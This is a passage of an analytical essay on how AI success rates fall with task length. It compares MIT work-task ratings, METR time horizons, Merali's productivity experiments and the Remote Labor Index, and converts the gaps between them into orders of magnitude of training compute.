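Here p is the share of acceptable answers and T is the time the task would take a person, in minutes. The curve is very flat, falling from a 70 percent success rate for five-minute tasks to 63 percent for one-hour tasks and 57 percent for ten-hour tasks. Tasks would have to become about 10¹⁶ times longer for success to fall from 90 to 10 percent.

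Mertens and colleagues call this pattern a "rising tide" because better models improve at tasks of every length by similar amounts. In the opposite pattern, a "crashing wave", models fail at nearly all tasks above a certain length until a better model suddenly succeeds at many of them.

Tasks may differ in difficulty even if the curve is flat, because length is only one source of difficulty. A success rate of 63 percent on one-hour tasks could mean that models have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at each task, or that they always succeed on 63 percent of the tasks and always fail on the rest. In the second case, the tasks' midpoints could be many OOMs apart. The two cases are hard to distinguish with these data because each answer received only one rating.

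### Differences between job families

The study sorts occupations into 22 job families. Success rates range from 49.8 percent in legal work to 69.0 percent in installation, maintenance and repair. The slope of success against task length is −0.39 in personal care and service and −0.29 in computing and mathematics. In half the families, the slope is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The best and worst families are 0.81 apart in log-odds. The leading models improved by 0.41 per year, so this gap equals about two years of progress. The gap is small, but averaging over a family hides its hardest tasks, and the screening had already removed many others.

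That screening narrows the spread, much as benchmark selection does. GPT-4 excluded tasks for which a language model seemed useless, and GPT-5 then rejected examples that needed anything other than text. Davidson added 2 OOMs to the benchmark spread partly to correct for this kind of selection, and the work tasks need some correction too. If AI failed at every task GPT-4 excluded, its success rate over the whole O\*NET list would be about 38 percent instead of 60. Many of the excluded tasks are mainly physical, but Davidson's definition includes the thinking involved in physical work.

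### Larger models and newer models

Model size is the closest proxy for training compute in the MIT data. Models with more than 100 billion parameters outperformed smaller ones by 0.47 in log-odds on five-minute tasks and by 0.28 on ten-hour tasks. Models released in 2025 outperformed older ones by 0.36 to 0.37 at both lengths. Mertens and colleagues suggest that long tasks may require additional training in combining shorter steps, which newer models may have had more of.

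When both effects were estimated together, the log-odds of success on a one-hour task were 0.31 higher for large models than for small ones, and 0.30 higher for new models than for old ones. If the large models typically used ten times the training compute of the small ones, the log-odds would rise by 0.31 per OOM, which implies a width of 14 OOMs. If the difference in compute was larger, the width would be greater.

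The trend over time is also slow. At 0.41 per year, going from 10 to 90 percent takes 10.7 years. Going from 20 to 99 percent, roughly the range of Davidson's gap, would take 14.6 years. If effective compute grew by 1 OOM per year, those 14.6 years would amount to about 15 OOMs, compared with Davidson's best guess of 4.

That figure is almost certainly too high, partly because rating errors make measured success rise more slowly than true success. If workers wrongly accepted a fifth of bad answers and wrongly rejected a fifth of good ones, measured success could only range from 20 to 80 percent, and a measured rate of 60 percent would mean a true rate of 67 percent. The log-odds of true success would then be growing by 0.74 per year, so true success would take 8 years to go from 20 to 99 percent. Workers rated only AI answers, so we can't tell from the data how often they would have rejected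 a competent person's work.

The calculation is also mostly extrapolation. In mid-2024, the fitted success rates for nearly all the tasks were between 44 and 67 percent. Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88 to 97 percent by 2030 if progress continues at the same pace, but they warn that other formulas could give different results at high success rates.

### METR's steeper curves

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found a much stronger effect of task length. They work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Skilled professionals made over 800 timed attempts at tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, which ranged from one second to 30 hours. AI agents then tried each task about eight times, and a program scored the results. Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve for each model:

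p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is how long the task takes a person, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. OpenAI's o3, for example, had a horizon of about 110 minutes.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average slope β of about 0.6 per doubling of task length, or 2.0 per tenfold increase, which is over seven times the MIT slope. On METR's curve, the tasks a model completes 80 percent of the time are about 5 times shorter than those it completes half the time, compared with more than 100,000 times shorter on the MIT curve. METR considers a time horizon meaningless when most models have a slope below 0.25 per doubling, and the MIT slope converts to 0.08.

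Mertens and colleagues put the slope in METR's data at 1.08 per tenfold increase, about half of METR's own figure. Their estimate is probably lower because they fitted one curve to all the models together. Combining models with very different horizons flattens the curve, just as mixing easy and hard items flattens a benchmark's curve.

Even on METR's tasks, length predicts difficulty unevenly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) refitted METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming a straight-line relationship between length and difficulty. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes but rose fairly steadily at other lengths. Extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

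Individual tasks also have steeper curves than the average for their length. When a model attempted the same task several times, it either always succeeded or always failed in 83 percent of cases, whereas the standard curve predicts about 60 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length and always failed on another third. Tasks that take people equally long can therefore have very different midpoints.

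### Converting time horizons into compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. They found that the time horizon grows as training compute to the power 0.454. With unchanged methods, each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the horizon by 10^0.454, or about 2.8.

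Combined with METR's slope, this means one OOM raises the log-odds of success on a task of fixed length by 0.454 × 2.0 = 0.9. Going from 10 to 90 percent success therefore takes about 4.9 OOMs, close to the 4 to 5 OOMs for the better-measured benchmarks in the GPT-3 series.

By the same exponent, a task ten times longer has a midpoint 1/0.454 = 2.2 OOMs higher, so the midpoints of one-minute and eight-hour tasks are 5.9 OOMs apart. The tasks between them would not be evenly spaced, because tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard.

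These conversions are rough. The exponent comes from two model families, and the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues also inferred the Qwen horizons from benchmark scores, so even this link between work tasks and compute depends partly on benchmarks.

Differences between kinds of work may add as much spread as differences in task length. METR estimated that in March 2025, horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning tasks. If the same exponent applied, closing that gap through compute alone would take 3.5 to 4.4 orders of magnitude more compute.

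Developers could probably have closed some of the gap with less compute. The makers of OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, traced 75 percent of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, which targeted training could address. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that by November 2026 the model scored 89.3 percent on part of a later version of OSWorld. METR nevertheless expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, and each tenfold difference would correspond to 2.2 orders of magnitude of compute.

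### Why the two studies disagree

METR's long tasks require an agent to take many steps in a working environment, where one uncorrected mistake can ruin the result, whereas the MIT tasks require a single written answer of at most 700 words, even when the work would take a person a week. Outlining a leadership programme may take little more reasoning than replying to a customer. METR found a similarly weak effect of length in tests of video understanding, probably because longer videos did not require many more steps. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7 percent of questions correctly on videos under two minutes long and 67.4 percent on videos of 30 to 60 minutes.

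Grading differs too. A program that tests code can detect a single error in hours of work, while a worker comparing five answers may miss errors, particularly in a plan that nobody will carry out. But METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program scored it. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that automatic scoring favours AI, because reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a program can score.

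Random mistakes by the raters can explain only a small part of the difference. If one verdict in five were wrong, as in the example above, the true MIT slope would be about −0.49 per tenfold increase in length, still a quarter of METR's. Mertens and colleagues also checked whether errors in workers' estimates of task length could explain the difference. The estimates would typically have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to flatten a slope of 1.08 to 0.27.

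METR's very short tasks don't explain the difference either. When Mertens and colleagues removed them, the slope in METR's data fell only from 1.08 to 0.99. The selection of the MIT tasks probably matters more. Long tasks are more likely than short ones to involve files, meetings or feedback from other people. The screening removed examples that depended on these, so the long tasks that remained were the ones most like short tasks.

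### What each study implies for an extra OOM

The table shows the success rates, in percent, that each curve implies. The METR columns describe a model with a one-hour horizon, before and after an extra OOM of training compute. The MIT data have no compute axis, so those columns show the leading models in mid-2024 and a year later.

| Task length | METR, before | METR, one OOM later | MIT, mid-2024 | MIT, one year later |
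|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 90 | 96 | 69 | 77 |
| 1 hour | 50 | 71 | 61 | 71 |
| 10 hours | 12 | 25 | 54 | 64 |

On METR's curve, the extra order of magnitude of training compute raises success most on tasks near the model's time horizon. For an employer who needs 90 percent reliability, the longest usable task grows from about 5 minutes to about 13. On the MIT curve, success rises by 8 to 10 percentage points at every task length but stays below 90 percent in both years.

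The midpoints for five-minute and ten-hour tasks are 4.6 OOMs apart on METR's curve. In the MIT data, ten-hour tasks reach any given success rate only about 1.6 years after five-minute tasks, or 1.6 OOMs if effective compute grows by 1 OOM per year.

METR's result applies better to work in which an agent must act, check the results and correct its mistakes over several hours. The MIT result covers far more occupations but mainly measures how well models draft text. An economy contains both kinds of work, and the spread across all tasks has to include the hardest ones, so it is probably closer to METR's figure than to MIT's.

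The flat MIT curve also makes time horizons misleading. The task length at which models reach a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months in that study, faster than the seven months in METR's original paper, but success at any fixed length rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points per year. When the curve is nearly flat, a small rise in success rates greatly increases the task length at which models reach a given rate.

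### Merali's experiments on compute and productivity

Two experiments by the economist Ali Merali connect training compute to professional work most directly. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), Merali randomly assigned 300 translators to work with one of 13 language models or with no AI. Each text took about ten minutes to translate, and experienced translators graded the results on a seven-point scale. For each tenfold increase in the model's training compute, translators took 12.3 percent less time and scored 0.25 points higher. Their earnings per minute, including bonuses for good work, rose by 16.1 percent.

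At that rate, halving the time would take 4 to 5 OOMs, depending on whether the savings add up or compound. Translators who had been slow on a first task without AI saved 21.1 percent of their time per OOM, compared with 4.9 percent for faster translators.

A second paper with the main title *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) extended the approach to more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, whose tasks, such as revising a report or analysing an experiment, took about 26 minutes on average. Using any of the 13 models raised their base earnings per minute by 81 percent. The effect of additional training compute was much less certain. A tenfold increase reduced task time by about 6 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a reduction of about 16 percent to an increase of 6 percent.

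Merali attributes 56 percent of the improvement over time to compute and 44 percent to better algorithms. This split depends on that uncertain estimate, which comes from an analysis that used compute instead of release date. Some of the benefit attributed to compute may therefore come from newer methods.

The quality results are more informative about automation. Merali also had experts grade answers that the models produced alone on tasks requiring no outside tools. Each OOM of training compute raised the average grade by 0.51 points out of 7. People working without AI averaged 3.52, and the best models scored above 6. Going from the unaided human average to a grade of 6 would therefore take about 4.9 OOMs. Some of the improvement again comes from newer methods, so the same gain would probably take more compute if methods stayed the same.

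People who used AI scored about 4.35 on average, whichever model they had. They improved on what the weakest models produced alone (3.3 to 3.7) but worsened what the strongest produced alone (5 to 6). Measuring productivity only through human users would therefore miss most of the models' improvement. The AI-only grades are more relevant to the effective FLOP gap, which concerns what AI can readily do, but they cover only a few analytical and writing tasks.

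AI helped much less on tasks that required several steps with outside tools, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. It raised total earnings by $0.34 per minute on these tasks, compared with $1.58 on the others. Participants had only a text chatbot with limited access to tools, so this difference partly reflects the experiment's setup.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark in October 2025, when the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent.

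The score's log-odds rose from −3.66 to −0.35 in 13 months, a gain of 3.3. Going from 10 to 90 percent requires a gain of 4.4 in log-odds, which would take about 17 months at that pace.

The estimate depends little on the starting score. If the true success rate in October 2025 was 2 or 3 percent, the full rise would take 16 or 18 months. A ceiling of 80 percent instead of 100 would also change little, giving about 16 months. The latest model, Fable 5.2, matters more because it accounts for almost 1 of the 3.3 units. Without it, the best score Anthropic lists is 21.3 percent, for Claude Opus 5.5, and the same calculation would give 24 months.

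This is far faster than the 10.7 years implied by the MIT ratings. The index measures a later period, and its agents can work on a project at length instead of giving one short answer. Many of its projects may also need a similar combination of skills and so become feasible at about the same time, as Davidson suggested for whole tasks.

Converting 17 months into orders of magnitude (OOMs) requires assuming a growth rate. Training compute grew by a factor of about 6.1 per year across the models in Merali's second experiment. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms added a factor of 3.5 per year, with a 95 percent interval from 1.9 to 37.

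| What grew | OOMs per year | Width in OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute only | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Compute and algorithms, low estimate | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Compute and algorithms, central estimate | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Compute and algorithms, high estimate | 2.4 | 3.4 |

The first row is too low because better methods produced part of the gain. The other rows assume that growth rates from earlier models still applied in 2026, and that better algorithms helped with freelance projects as much as with METR's software tasks. They also assume that the evaluators' standards, the agents' tools and the amount of work the agents put into each project stayed the same. The assumption about the amount of work is especially doubtful, since Anthropic ran Fable 5.2 at a "high effort" setting.
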